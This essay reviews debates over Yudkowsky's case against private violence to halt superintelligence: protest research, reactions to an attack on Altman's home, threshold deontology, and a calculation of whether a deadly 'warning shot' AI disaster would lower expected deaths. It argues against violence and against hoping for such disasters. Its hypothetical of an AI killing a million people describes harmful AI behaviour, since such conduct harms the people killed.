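Yudkowsky compares private violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which wouldn't work however desperate the parent was. A reader objected that this comparison misses how a violent person thinks. Puppies have nothing to do with cancer, but an AI executive has some influence on AI, so an attacker might imagine that removing him would gain time. The reader agreed that this reasoning was wrong but wanted a comparison that violent people would recognise. Yudkowsky answers this reasoning better with his examples of Hassabis and the rival companies than with the puppies.

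He also claims that nonviolent movements succeed more often, at least in states with working police forces, but the evidence is weaker than he suggests. A reader who had reviewed the research cited a 2021 analysis by Orazani and colleagues that combined experiments where people read news articles about protests. Nonviolent protest increased support for the cause by a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. Violent protest reduced support by 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no effect. These studies therefore support peaceful protest more clearly than they show that violence backfires. Another reader complained that such experiments don't measure how violent groups can intimidate people, and that researchers may be reluctant to publish findings in favour of violence.

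Other critics asked what people should do if governments refuse to act. One pointed out that the English Parliament fought Charles I because the king was breaking the rules, so the state isn't always the side that uses force predictably. This is a good objection to the idea that only existing governments can ever use force legitimately. But it doesn't justify private violence to stop superintelligence, because even a successful rebellion in one country would leave the datacentres in every other country running.

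Another critic thought violence might show how serious the danger was, as a hunger strike does. But a hunger striker risks only their own life, and the public can admire the sacrifice without feeling threatened. Yudkowsky notes that people who feared nuclear war after 1945 built a coalition, and eventually an international system to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, rather than attacking uranium mine owners to prove how worried they were.

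The reaction to the attack on Altman's home is some direct evidence that violence makes such a coalition harder to build. Nobody was hurt, but people who had wanted to discuss a treaty had to spend their time explaining that they opposed violence. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported that Krueger expected terrorism to discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to suppress dissent. Andrew Critch argued that activism by non-experts now did little good and carried a high risk of violence. Zvi described a White House official who treated talk of extinction as incitement. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted someone who did not blame the AI safety community but warned that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action.

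### Acts that would be wrong even if they worked

Zvi says that political violence would be immoral even if it improved humanity's chances of survival. He thinks that because almost everyone already agrees it is wrong, people who fear AI spend more time arguing that it wouldn't work.

Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay were still uneasy, because a long argument that terrorism would fail can make people wonder what its author would do if it would succeed. Yudkowsky's 2022 post invites this question, because he wrote that there might be an argument about breaking one's ethics if doing so would really save the world. When someone asked him about this in 2026, he denied saying that violence would be worth it if it worked, and pointed to his older essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)".

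It is safer to object to violence as both ineffective and wrong. A person who rejects it only because it is ineffective could change their mind after hearing a clever new plan. Someone who also thinks it is wrong has a reason to refuse the plan before finding the mistake in it.

Absolutists think the ban on killing innocent people has no exceptions, while threshold deontologists think it no longer applies when enough lives are at stake. Suppose the threshold is a million lives saved for each person killed. Killing one person would then be permissible if it were certain to save all eight billion others. But if it had only a one-in-100,000 chance of saving them, it would save 80,000 people on average, far below the threshold. A threshold deontologist could also require near-certainty that the act would succeed, because otherwise anyone with a frightening enough theory could claim permission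 to kill.

Häggström objects to developers who would gamble with everyone's lives without their consent, and the same objection applies to people who would kill others to stop those developers.

These objections also apply to lawful enforcement. An airstrike on a datacentre could kill guards and cleaners as well as the people who chose to break the ban. Defenders can answer that states may use force against a grave threat after giving fair warning, much as police may shoot a gunman who refuses to put down his weapon. That argument justifies the airstrike much better than it justifies risking a nuclear war, most of whose victims would have nothing to do with AI. Risking nuclear war therefore needs a stronger defence than the airstrike does, even if one treaty contains both proposals.

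Yudkowsky supports plain language about airstrikes partly because he thinks Hitler misread polite British warnings as weakness before he invaded Poland. A reader replied that Hitler had relied on his foreign minister, who had convinced himself that Britain was bluffing. If that is right, a clear warning is not enough to prevent a war, because the other side must also believe the threat.

### Would a smaller AI disaster help?

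Some people who would never cause a disaster still think a limited one could be good for humanity. If an AI killed a million people and governments responded by banning superintelligence, the ban might save everyone else. People often call such an event a warning shot.

The claim requires a comparison of expected deaths. Let p be the chance of extinction without the disaster, k the share of humanity that the disaster kills, and d the amount by which it lowers the survivors' chance of extinction. Without the disaster, the expected share of people killed is p. With it, the share is k + (1 − k)(p − d). The disaster reduces expected deaths if

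d > k(1 − p)/(1 − k).

The table shows how far the chance of extinction would have to fall, in percentage points.

| People killed in the disaster | Extinction otherwise 10% likely | 50% likely | 99% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.0001 |
| 80 million | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1 billion | Impossible | 7.1 | 0.14 |

The top-right entry is the lowest because almost all the victims would otherwise have died with everyone else. One entry is impossible because a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million deaths on average, so even eliminating that risk could not make up for a billion deaths.

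The required reductions look small, but that matters little unless people know whether the disaster would make extinction less likely at all. In the treaty example, suppose a disaster that killed a million people raised the chance of a treaty from 10% to 30%. The chance of survival would rise from 5.9% to 15.7%, which would save more than 700 million people on average. But governments might conclude that they needed stronger AI to defend themselves. If the chance of a treaty fell to 5%, the chance of survival would drop to about 3.5%, and nearly 200 million more people would die on average, besides the million killed by the disaster.

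Readers of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* drew different lessons from history. One reader thought that states respond to a dangerous technology only after a clear demonstration. Another noted that countries agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after Hiroshima and the Cuban Missile Crisis, and asked whether it would take a catastrophe to reach agreement on AI too.

Hiroshima is weak evidence for the value of a deadly warning. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the bombing, and by then the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had built nuclear weapons. The bombing had shown them how powerful such weapons were, which gave them a reason to want some. The Cuban missile crisis supports a more hopeful conclusion, since coming close to nuclear war was enough to frighten governments. Governments also agreed to phase out the chemicals that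 were destroying the ozone layer once scientists had good evidence of the damage, without a mass-casualty disaster first.

Yudkowsky himself doubts that a shock would help. In 2022 he wrote that people don't suddenly become more reasonable and careful when they are scared, however obvious it seems that they should. A deadly accident might lead to a ban on the kind of AI that caused it, or to a race to build a supposedly safer kind.

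Milder warnings have already had some influence. The Time essay came up at a White House press briefing soon after its publication. Yudkowsky reports that American supporters of a national ban on new datacentres asked for his opinion, and he told them that an AI built abroad could kill Americans just as easily. They later added restrictions on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules, and he thinks his comments may have contributed. The AI incidents that Christiano cites as evidence of danger also fell far short of mass death. None of this is close to a worldwide treaty, but anyone who hopes for a deadly disaster has to show that it would achieve more than such warnings, and that the difference would be worth the lives lost.

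Even if a disaster would reduce expected deaths, it would be better only than a worse future, and people would still have a duty to prevent it. Suppose a safety engineer finds a fault that could kill thousands of people and says nothing, hoping their deaths will frighten governments into a ban. She would be sacrificing those people without their consent for a political effect she couldn't predict. She could instead report the fault publicly, which would warn governments without killing anyone.
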